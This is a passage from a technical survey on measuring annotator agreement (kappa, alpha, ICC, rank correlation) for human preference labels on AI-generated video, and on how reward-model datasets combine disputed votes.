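Scores that bunch together cause a similar problem. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated explanations on a scale from 0 to 10. On one criterion, 92% of their averaged scores were within one point of each other, but alpha was −0.043. Scores varied so little between items that even small differences between the annotators were as large as chance would produce. The same could happen with video if every clip came from one strong generator and nearly all the scores were 4 or 5.

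In pairwise comparisons, Fleiss' kappa also depends on which clip is called A, which is arbitrary. Swapping the two clips in pair 3 would turn its four votes for B into votes for A. Raw agreement would still be 0.525, but A would now have 70% of all votes, which would raise chance agreement to 0.54 and lower kappa from 0.23 to −0.03. Researchers can avoid this by counting every pair in both orders, which gives a kappa of 0.26 whichever clip is called A. Assigning the letters at random also works well if there are many pairs. A dataset that always stores the new model's clip as A may have a misleadingly low kappa if that model usually wins.

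### One annotator or the average of several

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items instead of differences between annotators. To calculate the simplest version for the example, let A, tie and B be 1, 0 and −1. The between-item mean square, $MS_B$, measures how far the items' average scores lie from the overall average, and the within-item mean square, $MS_W$, how far annotators' scores lie from the average for the same item. With $k$ annotators per item,

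$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)MS_W}, \qquad \text{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B}$$

ICC(1,1) is the reliability of one annotator's score, and ICC(1,k) is the reliability of the average of $k$ scores. In the example, where $MS_B$ = 2.8 and $MS_W$ = 0.425, reliability is 0.53 for one annotator and 0.85 for the average of all five.

The average of several votes is more reliable than a single vote because individual errors partly cancel out. The estimated variance is 0.475 for real differences between the pairs and 0.425 for noise in a single vote. Averaging five votes leaves the first figure unchanged but divides the second by five, to 0.085, so the share of variance that comes from real differences rises from 0.53 to 0.85. With 20 similar annotators, it would reach 0.96. The annotators would still agree with each other no more than before, and the average would still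 contain any bias they all share.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that a dataset of averaged ratings should report the reliability of the average, because the figure for one rater understates the quality of the data. They repeated a word-similarity study twice and calculated this reliability in three ways, with very similar results. Conversely, when a reward model will learn from single votes, the figure for averages overstates the reliability of its data. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of video generators, reports an alpha of 0.744 for single human scores and an ICC of 0.936 for the averages.

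James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists six versions of the ICC. The second number or letter in the brackets shows whether the figure is for one rater or an average. The first shows how the study uses its raters:

- ICC(1) is for items that different random groups of people judge.
- ICC(2) is for one group that judges every item and stands for a larger population of possible raters. A general tendency to score high or low counts as error.
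- ICC(3) is for one group whose members are the only raters of interest, and it ignores such tendencies.

In the example, ICC(1), ICC(2) and ICC(3) are 0.53, 0.54 and 0.66 for one annotator, and 0.85, 0.86 and 0.91 for the annotators' average. ICC(3) is highest because it excludes annotator 3's general leaning towards A and annotator 5's towards B.

### Rank correlation with the mean score

Spearman's rank correlation shows whether two sets of scores put the items in the same order. It is often used to compare one annotator, or an AI judge, with the average of a group. If $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the ranks of item $i$ in the two sets, with equal scores sharing their average rank, then

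$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar{r})(s_i-\bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar{r})^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}}$$

Annotator 1's votes correlate at 0.95 with the mean scores of the four pairs. That figure is inflated because the means include annotator 1's own votes. The correlation with the mean of the other four annotators is 0.83.

James describes correlations as measures of association, not of strict agreement. If one annotator scores every clip two points lower than another, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score. This gap is acceptable for ranking clips, but not for deciding which ones are good enough to publish.

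The table lists the results for the 20 votes.

| Measure | Result | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.525 | Any labels, next to a chance-corrected figure |
| Relaxed match | 0.50 or 0.875 | Scores, next to exact agreement |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.09 to 0.64 | Two annotators judging the same items |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.23 | Unordered answers, equally many per item |
| Nominal alpha | 0.27 | Unordered answers, some possibly missing |
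| Ordinal alpha | 0.47 | Ordered answers, some possibly missing |
| ICC(1,1) | 0.53 | Numerical scores used singly |
| ICC(1,k) | 0.85 | Numerical scores used as averages |
| Rank correlation with the mean | 0.83 or 0.95 (annotator 1) | Comparing orders |

### What happens when researchers discard pairs

Researchers often remove pairs that annotators disagreed about, since uncertain labels may do more harm than good in training. Calculating agreement after this step gives a higher figure, even though the annotators are no better at the task. In the example, removing pair 4 raises Fleiss' kappa from 0.23 to 0.38, and removing pair 2 as well raises it to 0.66. Removing both pairs raises raw agreement from 0.525 to 0.80, but chance agreement only from 0.38 to 0.42.

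Discarding the pairs on which annotators disagree can make agreement look perfect even when the labels are random. If three annotators each choose between the two videos by tossing a coin, they will all agree on about a quarter of the pairs, and kappa calculated on only those pairs will be 1.

Leaving out items that annotators disagree on can raise the reported agreement. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier study of students' written reflections that kept only the sentences on which most annotators agreed and then reported kappas of 0.48 to 0.86. The 2026 paper instead calculates alpha on all of its texts, which better reflects how consistently people can apply the categories to new material. Re-annotation can also raise the reported agreement. *WorldReasonBench* flags scores that are far apart, has people judge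 those videos again, and calculates agreement on the final scores.

Researchers can still discard pairs, but they should first measure agreement on a random sample. To find out how reliable the remaining labels are, they can ask new annotators to judge some of the pairs they kept. The new votes are a fairer check because they did not affect which pairs were kept.

### "Substantial" agreement and other verbal bands

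Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Reward Lightning*, for example, describes its kappa of 0.68 as substantial agreement.

The same figure would get a different label on other scales. *Observational Review and Analysis of Concussion*, a study of rugby injuries on video, uses McHugh's stricter bands, in which 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". Krippendorff's usual standard for alpha is 0.80, with values from 0.667 enough for tentative conclusions, so an alpha of 0.68 would barely support even those. An ICC of 0.80 is "good" on the Koo and Li scale used in *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling*, but "excellent" on the Cicchetti scale used in *A Reliable Method to Assess Keel Bone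 Fractures in Laying Hens*.

Landis and Koch based their limits on opinion, not evidence. Their labels also depend on more than how accurate the annotators are, so the same word can describe very different annotators. The two people who are right 85% of the time have "moderate" agreement with two possible answers and "substantial" agreement with five. In the worked example, discarding two pairs turns "fair" agreement into "substantial". Zapf and colleagues also warn against general cut-offs because the figures depend on how common each answer is. Different measures are not interchangeable either. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) points out that a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 does not necessarily show better reliability than an alpha of 0.79, since kappa tends to be higher when annotators use the answers with different frequencies.

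Even with the same measure and guidelines, agreement can fall into a different band depending on who the annotators are. In the dataset of unstated arguments, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, mainly because different annotators worked on them.

*Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) proposes a comparison that doesn't need fixed bands. Researchers collect the labels twice, with separate groups of annotators, and calculate

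$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

Here $d_o$ is the average disagreement between an answer from one group and an answer from the other on the same item, and $d_e$ is the same average when the two answers can come from any items. If agreement between groups is about as high as agreement within them, repeating the collection with new people would probably give similar results, even if tastes vary and all the figures are modest. If agreement is high within each group but low between them, each group has probably learned its own standard. The drawback is the cost of collecting at least part of the dataset twice.

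### What a dataset paper needs to report

Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, complained that many studies use the wrong statistics or leave out what readers need to interpret them. *Reward Lightning* gives more detail than many papers, including the formula for Fleiss' kappa, a description of the sample and a margin of ±0.03. But it doesn't specify whether the kappa is for the annotators' 1-to-3 ratings of single clips or for the win, tie and lose labels calculated from them. That calculation turns small differences into ties, so the two kappas could differ greatly.

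To make an agreement figure interpretable, a paper should state:

- the exact measure, including whether it treats answers as ordered and whether it describes one annotator or an average;
- which answers went into it, and whether annotators had already discussed or revised them;
- how the researchers chose the items, how many they discarded and why;
- how many people judged each item, and whether the same people judged all of them;
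- raw agreement and the frequency of each answer, including ties, separately for each dimension;
- a confidence interval, which shows how much the figure might change with a different sample of items.

Zapf and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to calculate the confidence interval. Researchers draw items at random from their sample, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. They keep all the votes on each item, recalculate the measure, and repeat the process about 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The standard formula for Fleiss' kappa gave intervals that were too narrow in most of their simulations. If a dataset has several pairs per prompt, drawing prompts with all their pairs is safer than drawing individual pairs, because pairs that share a prompt may be easy or hard for the same reason.

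Publishing each annotator's individual votes, with names replaced by codes, would let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

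## How far annotators of generated video agree and why they differ

Published agreement on generated video ranges from slightly below zero to 0.92, and both extremes come from largely the same research team. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had people score short clips on five aspects for a dataset called VideoFeedback. In one trial, the annotators agreed slightly less on one aspect than they would have by chance. A year later, agreement (alpha) for the dataset behind *VideoScore2* was at least 0.78 on every dimension. The clips, the scale and the annotator training had all changed, so the two figures don't show whether the second group was better at the task.

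### The reported figures

Two of the collections in the table below had unusual aims. *UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a test for AI judges, built from 4,042 comparisons that the researchers labelled themselves, each on one of 15 aspects. *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to predict which generator a particular user would like, so its nine annotators ranked clips from 30 generators and each person's rankings were kept separate.

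| Source | Task | Annotators | Items behind the figure | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, crowd | Better of two clips, six questions | 5 per pair | Random pairs | Alpha | 0.177 to 0.451 |
| He and colleagues, trial 1 | Scores from 1 to 3, five aspects | 20 in all | 30 videos | Alpha | 0.365 to 0.540 |
| He and colleagues, trial 2 | Same | 20 in all | 100 videos | Alpha | −0.106 to 0.620 |
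| *VideoScore2*, trial 1 | Scores from 1 to 5, three dimensions | 15 in all | 30 videos | Alpha | 0.827 to 0.921 |
| *VideoScore2*, trial 2 | Same | 15 in all | 30 videos | Alpha | 0.776 to 0.906 |
| Wang and colleagues | Better of two clips, "same good" or "same bad" | Original label plus 3 people | 50 per aspect, all from pairs the researchers felt sure about | Fleiss' kappa | 0.803 |
| *Reward Lightning* | Scores from 1 to 3, turned into win, tie or lose | 5 | 1,000 random pairs | Fleiss' kappa | 0.68 |
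| *WorldReasonBench* | Scores from 1 to 5, three dimensions combined | 2 or more per video, 15 in all | About 1,400 videos, with extra ratings for disputed ones | Alpha; ICC of averages | 0.744; 0.936 |
| Chen and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 5 | 19 | 1,130 videos, without outlying scores | Rank correlation with the mean | 0.759 and 0.810 |
| Tam and colleagues | Ranking of up to six clips | 9 in all | 19,338 comparisons in which two people each had a preference | Raw agreement | 57% to 85% |

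Some of these agreement figures cover only a small part of the data. The 20 annotators in the study by He and colleagues each rated 1,000 to 2,000 videos, and the dataset has 33,600 human-scored videos, so most videos must have had a single rater. Measuring agreement requires at least two raters, so the only evidence of how reliable those single-rater labels are comes from the two trials, which covered 130 videos in total.

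### Figures on different scales

Chen and colleagues' 0.810 looks better than the 0.744 in *WorldReasonBench*, but the first figure compares each annotator with the average of all 19, which is much steadier than one person's scores. If $c$ is the typical linear correlation between one annotator and the average of $N$ equally reliable annotators, two of those annotators correlate with each other at about

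$$r = \frac{Nc^2 - 1}{N - 1}$$

Chen and colleagues' linear correlations were 0.803 for perceptual quality and 0.762 for prompt alignment, which imply a correlation between two annotators, $r$, of about 0.63 and 0.56. *WorldReasonBench* reports the average rank correlation between two annotators directly, at 0.784 for the combined score and 0.676 to 0.766 for the separate dimensions. Compared by pairs of annotators, agreement was higher in *WorldReasonBench*, even though its headline figure was lower.

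Raw agreement percentages can mislead even more. *PhyMotion* (2026), a paper on generating video of people who move plausibly, reports that annotators comparing two clips agreed 91% to 97% of the time. The interface preselected "Tie", and skipped questions counted as ties. Two annotators who left "Tie" selected on 95% of questions and answered the rest at random would agree about 90% of the time.

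*SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites about 89% agreement on Xu and colleagues' yes/no checklist as a sign that simple questions make annotators consistent. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be 0.78 if half of the answers were "yes", but only 0.39 if nine in ten were.

### Which pairs the researchers kept

Wang and colleagues labelled only the pairs they could judge confidently and dropped the rest. Three people who hadn't worked on the original labels then labelled 50 of the remaining samples for each aspect. The kappa of 0.803 covers the original and new labels together. It shows that others usually agree with an experienced researcher on pairs the researcher finds clear. A test for AI judges needs such pairs, because a judge shouldn't lose marks where there is no settled answer. But the kappa is a poor guide to how often people would agree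 on unfiltered pairs of generated clips.

*WorldReasonBench* filters pairs in the opposite direction, removing mostly easy ones. Its researchers averaged the annotators' scores for each video and compared the averages to form 7,295 candidate pairs. They kept every pair whose averages differed by up to 1.5 points but only 15% of those that differed by more than 3, which left 5,969 pairs. The reported alpha measures agreement on the scores, and people would probably agree less if they compared the remaining pairs directly.

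### Extra ratings for disputed videos

At least two people rated each video in *WorldReasonBench*. If two ratings differed by more than one point on any dimension, or three ratings spanned more than two points, the video went to additional annotators until it had at least four ratings. The researchers did not discard a rating merely because it disagreed with others. Based on the published counts, each video received about 3.3 ratings on average.

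This procedure gives better averages, but it can also raise the measured agreement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose two people give a video 2 and 5, a gap of three points. If two more people give it 3 and 4, the average gap between any two of the four ratings is 1.67. The average gap will tend to shrink like this in videos that get extra ratings, because the rule selected them for an unusually large first gap. The effect is limited because the original ratings still count and a disputed video weighs more in alpha once it has more ratings. Calculating alpha on only the first two ratings of every video would show how large the effect was.

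Agreement is also harder to interpret when reviewers can see earlier answers. For *GenVideoLens* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot generated video, annotators answered yes/no questions about signs of fakery. Expert reviewers, who could see all the previous answers, then decided the items with low agreement. Agreement calculated after this review would partly measure how often the experts adopted an earlier answer, so agreement on the independent first answers would be more informative.

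### The gap in quality between clips

TasteRoute shows most directly how much agreement depends on the clips. All nine annotators first attended a meeting on the interface and on what counts as a fault, such as malformed text. Tam and colleagues deliberately left taste out of this training. The annotators rated each clip "reject", "borderline" or "accept" on four criteria (readable text, consistent motion, realistic subjects and following the prompt) and for overall acceptability. They then ranked the clips by which they would rather receive, with ties allowed.

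Tam and colleagues looked at every comparison in which two annotators both preferred one of the clips, and sorted these by the faults that the annotators had marked:

- If either annotator had rejected either clip, they preferred the same one 83–85% of the time.
- If both clips were acceptable but one had a defect flag, they agreed 64–66% of the time.
- If both clips were clean, they agreed 57% of the time on clips made from text and 62% on clips made from a text and a picture.

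Annotators answering at random would agree 50% of the time. If both answers are equally common, these percentages correspond to kappas of roughly 0.7, 0.3 and 0.14 to 0.24. So the same nine people, using the same interface, produced figures that cover most of the range in the table.

The datasets with high agreement also tend to have large differences in quality between videos. In *WorldReasonBench*, the best generator averaged 3.82 out of 5 and the worst 1.21. *VideoScore2* sorted more than 20 generators into four quality levels and drew ten from across the levels for each prompt. Wang and colleagues compared clips from several generators. Clips from Open-Sora 1.2 were rated better or equally good on single-frame quality in 3.3% of their comparisons, and clips from Movie Gen Video in 96.4%.

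When annotators give scores, the bunching described earlier adds to this effect. If annotators' errors have a variance of 0.4 and real differences between videos have a variance of 1.6, the reliability of one score is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. If all the clips come from similar generators and the real variance is only 0.2, reliability falls to 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, with the same errors.

The worst agreement results in VideoFeedback probably arose because most scores were the same. *SoliReward* attributes them to unclear boundaries between score levels, but on visual quality, the share of matching scores rose from 0.733 in the first trial to 0.787 in the second, while alpha fell from 0.481 to 0.078. If that share is raw agreement, the reported kappa of 0.088 implies that random answers would have matched about 77% of the time, as they would if nearly nine in ten scores were the same. Factual consistency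 follows the same pattern, with more matches and an alpha of −0.106. On text alignment, the share of matching scores fell from 0.678 to 0.570, so annotators did disagree more, and *SoliReward*'s explanation may apply there.

Annotators can agree closely even when the two videos in a pair don't differ greatly. Most of the pairs that people labelled for *Reward Lightning* came from one generator with different seeds, and kappa was still 0.68. The five annotators had practised together until their agreement stopped changing, and the researchers excluded pairs with black screens, subtitles or severe distortion. The high agreement may be due more to the annotators' shared standard than to pairs in which one video was obviously better.

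### Whether text alignment draws more agreement

The prompt tells annotators what a video should show, which is a reason to expect them to agree most about text alignment. The table compares agreement on text alignment with agreement on other dimensions in the same studies. For motion, the table uses temporal consistency from He and colleagues and motion naturalness from Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' percentages show how often three new annotators chose the original label.

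| Source | Text alignment | Motion | Visual quality | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, crowd (alpha) | 0.366 | 0.249 | 0.451 | 0.297 |
| Zhang and colleagues, trained laboratory (alpha) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.339 | 0.284 |
| He and colleagues, trial 1 (alpha) | 0.540 | 0.453 | 0.481 | – |
| He and colleagues, trial 2 (alpha) | 0.205 | 0.579 | 0.078 | – |
| *VideoScore2*, trial 1 (alpha) | 0.827 | – | 0.921 | – |
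| *VideoScore2*, trial 2 (alpha) | 0.776 | – | 0.906 | – |
| Chen and colleagues (correlation) | 0.759 | – | 0.810 | – |
| Wang and colleagues (matches) | 88.0% | 78.7% | 90.0% | – |

Annotators did not consistently agree more on text alignment than on other criteria. In Zhang and colleagues' study, text alignment drew more agreement than motion among crowd annotators but less among trained laboratory annotators. The order also reversed between He and colleagues' two trials. Only Zhang and colleagues also asked about overall preference, and text alignment drew more agreement than overall preference in one of their groups and less in the other. Text alignment usually drew less agreement than visual quality.

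Annotators can check a clip against the same prompt and still disagree about how much each mismatch matters. If the prompt specifies three blue square blocks and the clip has four, one annotator may deduct a point and another may call the clip a failure. Agreement also depends on what the prompt describes. Wang and colleagues' new annotators matched the original label 92.0% of the time on whether things looked as described, but 84.7% of the time on whether they moved as described.

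Somewhat better evidence suggests that annotators agree less on motion than on appearance. Motion naturalness had the fewest matches of Wang and colleagues' 15 aspects, although their broader question about quality over time reached 88.0%. In *MotionInsight* (2026), a dataset on how objects move in generated clips, alpha was 0.798 for whether objects stay the same, 0.743 for physical plausibility and 0.685 for continuous motion. *Animation2Code* (2026), which covers animations that AI models write as computer code, reports 0.81 for appearance and 0.73 for timing, excluding ties. *WorldReasonBench* is an exception, with nearly equal values for consistency over time (0.648) and visual appeal (0.649). The gaps are mostly small, and Wang and colleagues had only 150 votes per aspect, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

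### Missed faults, unclear instructions and taste

None of these figures shows why two people disagreed. In the invented record, Annotator 2 preferred the motion in clip A, while the others chose clip B even though a leg vanishes in it. The others may have missed the leg, seen it but counted it under visual quality, or noticed it but minded it less than Annotator 2 did. Researchers could find out by pointing to the leg and asking again. Someone who had missed it might switch to clip A, while someone who prefers the lively run in clip B would not. If an annotator thought the leg belonged under a different question, the guidelines need fixing.

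Collections rarely include this step, so the evidence on each cause is indirect. The most useful evidence on missed faults may come from TasteRoute, where two annotators chose different clips in 15–17% of comparisons even though one of them had rejected a clip. The annotators had learned together what counts as a fault, so unclear definitions should matter less here. The other annotator may have missed the fault, or may have seen it and liked the clip anyway.

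Annotators can also agree that something is wrong with a clip but disagree about what. In *MotionInsight*, they selected the causes of each failure from a list. The overlap between two annotators, calculated as the number of causes both selected divided by the number either selected, averaged 0.61. If one person picks two causes and the other picks the same two plus a third, the overlap is 0.67.

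Unclear instructions are easier to identify as a cause of disagreement because researchers can rewrite them and check whether agreement improves. For *Analytic Score Optimization for Multi Dimension Video Quality Assessment*, annotators first scored 2,000 videos and gave a short reason for each score. The researchers searched these reasons for recurring misunderstandings and revised the manual, and agreement was substantially higher in the main collection. The annotators also had more training and practice by then, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new manual. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained annotators has the same limitation. During their main collection, He and colleagues found that several annotators gave high scores to poor videos, and corrected them individually. It is hard to say whether those annotators had misunderstood the instructions or were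 just lenient.

Annotators can disagree on some questions even when the guidelines define them carefully. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), six students rated 50 videos, with three ratings per video. The paper reports that ratings became more opinionated and noisier when a clip broke the laws of physics. Everyone may see that a ball falls upwards, but a 5-point scale has no rule for how far to lower the score of a clip that is otherwise fine.

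### How much of the disagreement is taste

The 57–62% agreement on clean clips in TasteRoute suggests that taste matters a great deal once clips have no obvious faults. But agreement could also be low because clean clips are so similar that annotators choose almost at random. Unlike random choices, taste should persist, so someone who prefers a still camera today should also prefer it next week.

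Tam and colleagues trained a separate model on each annotator's past choices, then tested the models on new pairs about which two annotators had disagreed. A model that ignores who is choosing scores exactly 50% on these pairs, because it is right about one annotator and wrong about the other. The personal models scored 55.2%, so some of the disagreement reflects stable differences in taste. The models were given only the request and the name of the generator, not the clips, so they could not learn that an annotator liked a particular face or colour. Taste could therefore explain much more of the disagreement than the score suggests.

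The disagreement was spread across the annotators rather than caused by one or two odd people. Each of the nine agreed with the others on 63–79% of comparisons. But Tam and colleagues found that the generator the other annotators liked best for a prompt was also the remaining annotator's favourite only 34–55% of the time. A random pick would have matched 19–28% of the time. For one prompt, all three annotators found every clip acceptable, and the clip that won overall was everyone's second choice.

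The subject of the prompt explained little of the disagreement between annotators. Tam and colleagues checked 16 attributes, and only cartoon or 3D style clearly changed agreement on clean clips. It raised agreement by 18 percentage points, for reasons they don't explain.

As generators improve, their faults become rarer. If agreement on clips without faults stays near 60%, newer training data may show lower agreement than older data even if the annotators are just as careful.

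### Whether people agree with themselves

Asking annotators to judge the same pair of videos twice would help separate differences in taste from careless mistakes. Two people with identical taste who make independent mistakes at the same rate should agree with each other about as often as each repeats their own answers. If annotators repeat their own answers far more often than they agree with other people, the gap must come from differences in taste or in how they read the instructions.

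Little has been published on how consistently annotators of generated video rate the same video twice. The closest figures come from *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), a study of spoken descriptions of film scenes for blind audiences. Two experts, one for Italian and one for German, rated some descriptions twice. The kappas between their first and second ratings of overall quality were 0.72 and 0.80. They were much less consistent about some errors. Kappa was 0.56 to 0.72 for faulty grammar, but 0.29 for badly described characters and 0.04 for missing context, which is hardly better than chance.

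If video annotators are no more consistent than these experts, a kappa of 0.8 *between* annotators is about as high as one could expect on an unfiltered sample. A higher kappa is a reason to check which items the researchers kept. However, two people judging text can't establish a limit for video.

### Differences between groups

There is also little evidence on whether different kinds of people prefer different clips. Zhang and colleagues used both crowd annotators and trained laboratory annotators, but their results can't settle the question because both groups had studied the same guidelines. In Wang and colleagues' study, outside annotators agreed with the researchers' labels 88% of the time on average, but this figure covers only pairs that the researchers had found clear.

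Four of TasteRoute's annotators were ordinary users and five were professional video creators, but Tam and colleagues don't report whether the professionals agreed more with one another than with the ordinary users. With groups this small, a difference would be hard to tell from individual taste. *WorldReasonBench* also mixed researchers with people who use video generators in their work, and gives one agreement figure for everyone. Comparisons by age, country or language would need far larger groups, such as the phone users Rapidata recruits.

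## Turning several votes into one label or score

In the invented beach record, the three annotators answered B, A and B on motion quality. DPO needs one winner per pair, so researchers have to combine such answers or drop the pair. To rank generators, they also have to turn thousands of votes into one score per generator.

### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to store the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, each annotator picks the better clip 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three annotators are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. For an odd number $n$ of annotators who are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

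$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

An accuracy of 70% per annotator is plausible for close pairs, because two such annotators would agree 58% of the time, and Tam and colleagues found 57–62% agreement on clean clips.

Annotators' mistakes are often not independent, though. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs, the better-looking clip has a brief fault that most people miss, so each annotator is right only 30% of the time. On the other pairs, each is right 80% of the time. Average accuracy is still 70%, but extra votes help much less than they would if mistakes were independent.

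| Annotators | Every pair equally hard | A fifth of pairs with an easily missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

The last column stays close to 80% as votes are added, because the majority becomes almost always wrong on pairs with a missed fault and almost always right on the rest. On pairs with a missed fault, a single vote is right 30% of the time, but the majority of nine votes is right only 10% of the time. A shared preference for nearly still clips would have the same effect.

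Asking the same person again helps even less. One annotator in the *WorldJen* study, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, while different annotators agreed on average only 66.9% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Only one person repeated the task, but this is more direct evidence than the repeated ratings of audio descriptions in the previous section.

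When evaluators can choose a tie, there may be no majority. For its final comparison of generators, *Reward Lightning* required at least three of five evaluators to give the same answer and sent the remaining pairs to a second panel.

### Giving disputed pairs to a reviewer

In the VideoReward collection, a reviewer decided the label whenever the annotators disagreed. This beats a majority vote only if the reviewer is right more often than the majority on the disputed pairs. With two possible answers and three annotators who are each right 70% of the time, 63% of pairs have a two-to-one split, and the majority is right on 70% of those. A reviewer who is also right on 70% of them leaves overall accuracy at 78%. If the reviewer is right on 90%, perhaps after checking the videos frame by frame, overall accuracy rises to 91%.

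The labels on hard pairs then depend heavily on the reviewer. If one person reviews them all, a reward model may learn that person's taste on the pairs where other people disagree.

Liu and colleagues used a lighter version to compare their generator before and after training. Two annotators judged each sample, and a third settled disagreements. If the third judges independently, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three. When each annotator is right 70% of the time, the first two disagree on 42% of the samples, so the third has to judge only those.

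### Discarding disputed pairs

Fu and colleagues took a majority vote and then removed pairs with low agreement. A strict version of this filter would keep only unanimous pairs. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, 37% of the pairs would remain, and 93% of those would have the right label.

That may be a good trade-off for DPO, which treats every winner as equally certain. But the reward model or generator isn't trained on close pairs, which become more common as generators improve. The filter doesn't remove mistakes that all the annotators share. On the pairs with an easily missed fault, the three annotators are also unanimous 37% of the time, and 93% of those labels are wrong.

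Filtering before setting aside test data also makes the test easier. Fu and colleagues drew their 4,800 test pairs from the filtered pool, so their reward model's 89% accuracy was measured on pairs on which annotators largely agreed. It doesn't show how well the model handles the pairs they removed. Filtering also raises kappa, as the earlier example showed.

### Keeping the split of votes

A soft label keeps the disagreement. If four of five annotators choose clip A, the label is 0.8 instead of "A wins". Let $q$ be the share of votes for A and $r_A$ and $r_B$ the reward model's scores for the clips. Training then minimizes

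$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(r_A-r_B) - (1-q)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The loss is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 1.39 for a four-to-one split and 0.41 for three to two. A hard label would push the scores ever further apart in both cases. Researchers can get the same effect by training on every vote as a separate example, since the average loss is identical.

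Soft labels keep hard pairs in the training data while teaching the model that the clips are close. They also keep any bias that annotators share, and a few votes give only a rough estimate of how viewers would split. If 70% of all viewers would choose A, five annotators will split three to two, in either direction, 44% of the time.

*Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes "calibrated distributional reward learning", which replaces disputed ratings with a model's predictions rather than using soft labels. The paper uses Video-Bench, a public dataset in which four annotators rated each video. It counts a video as consistent if three of its four ratings matched and the fourth was within a point of them. By this standard, annotators disagreed on 28.8% of videos for actions and 42.9% for motion. Zhai and colleagues trained a scoring model on the consistent videos, used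 its predictions as the ratings for the disputed ones, and then trained a reward model on both groups.

That reward model predicts a probability for each possible score, but its training target for each video is a single score. The target for a video that split the annotators therefore shows no more uncertainty than the target for one they agreed on. One part of the loss, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the predicted probabilities would have to move to match the target. With a single-score target, that distance is smallest when the prediction has no spread, so it discourages uncertain predictions. The replacement scores also come from a model trained only on easy cases, so they are guesses about what people prefer in hard ones.

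Accuracy on pairs with a winner was 83.3% for actions, up from 80.3% when training on all the original ratings, and 87.9% for motion, up from 86.4%. But Zhai and colleagues tested on only 100 pairs, and the percentages suggest that 66 of them had a winner, which would mean gains of two pairs for actions and one for motion. With ties counted, the gain on motion was larger, from 65.7% to 71.7%. The method may help, but the test was too small to establish by how much.

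Zhai and colleagues also found that noisy ratings harmed training on pairs more than training on single scores. Video-Bench contains ratings, so its pairs presumably came from subtracting one noisy rating from another. Liu and colleagues got better results with comparisons, but their annotators compared the clips directly, so the two findings don't conflict.

### Labels that follow from a rule

The annotators for *Reward Lightning* rated single clips from 1 to 3, and a formula chose the winner. After removing pairs with severe defects or no acceptable clip, the researchers calculated each clip's total as

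$$S = 2 \times \text{text alignment} + 2 \times \text{motion quality} + \text{visual quality}$$

The higher total wins, but a difference of 1 or less is a tie. Visual quality counts half as much because it varies less when only the random seed changes.

Suppose beach clip A scores 1 for text alignment, 2 for motion and 3 for visual quality, while clip B scores 3, 2 and 2. Their weighted totals are 9 and 12, so B wins. A one-point lead on motion or text alignment alone is enough to win, but a one-point lead on visual quality alone produces a tie. Two clips also tie if one scores a point higher on visual quality and the other a point higher on motion. An annotator comparing the tied clips directly might have had a firm preference.

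The result can also depend on when the researchers combine the five annotators' ratings, which *Reward Lightning* doesn't specify. Suppose three annotators' totals put A ahead by 2 and the other two put B ahead by 2. If each annotator's totals count as one vote, A wins three to two. If the researchers average the totals first, A leads by only 0.4 and the pair is labeled a tie.

In the 17,000 pairs that needed no ratings, real videos were automatically labeled better than generated ones, and videos generated with the full number of steps better than those generated with only a few. These labels are cheap and consistent, but some may be wrong, since a viewer might well prefer a polished generated video of a beach to shaky real footage.

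The few-step pairs were still useful for training. With ties counted, accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench was 72.2% with the full dataset and 68.5% without them. Leaving out the real videos lowered it further.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise results into scores. It gives each clip a positive strength $p$ and assumes that the odds of A beating B are $p_A$ to $p_B$:

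$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

Strengths have to be positive, so reward models produce a score $r$ that can take any value and set $p = e^r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

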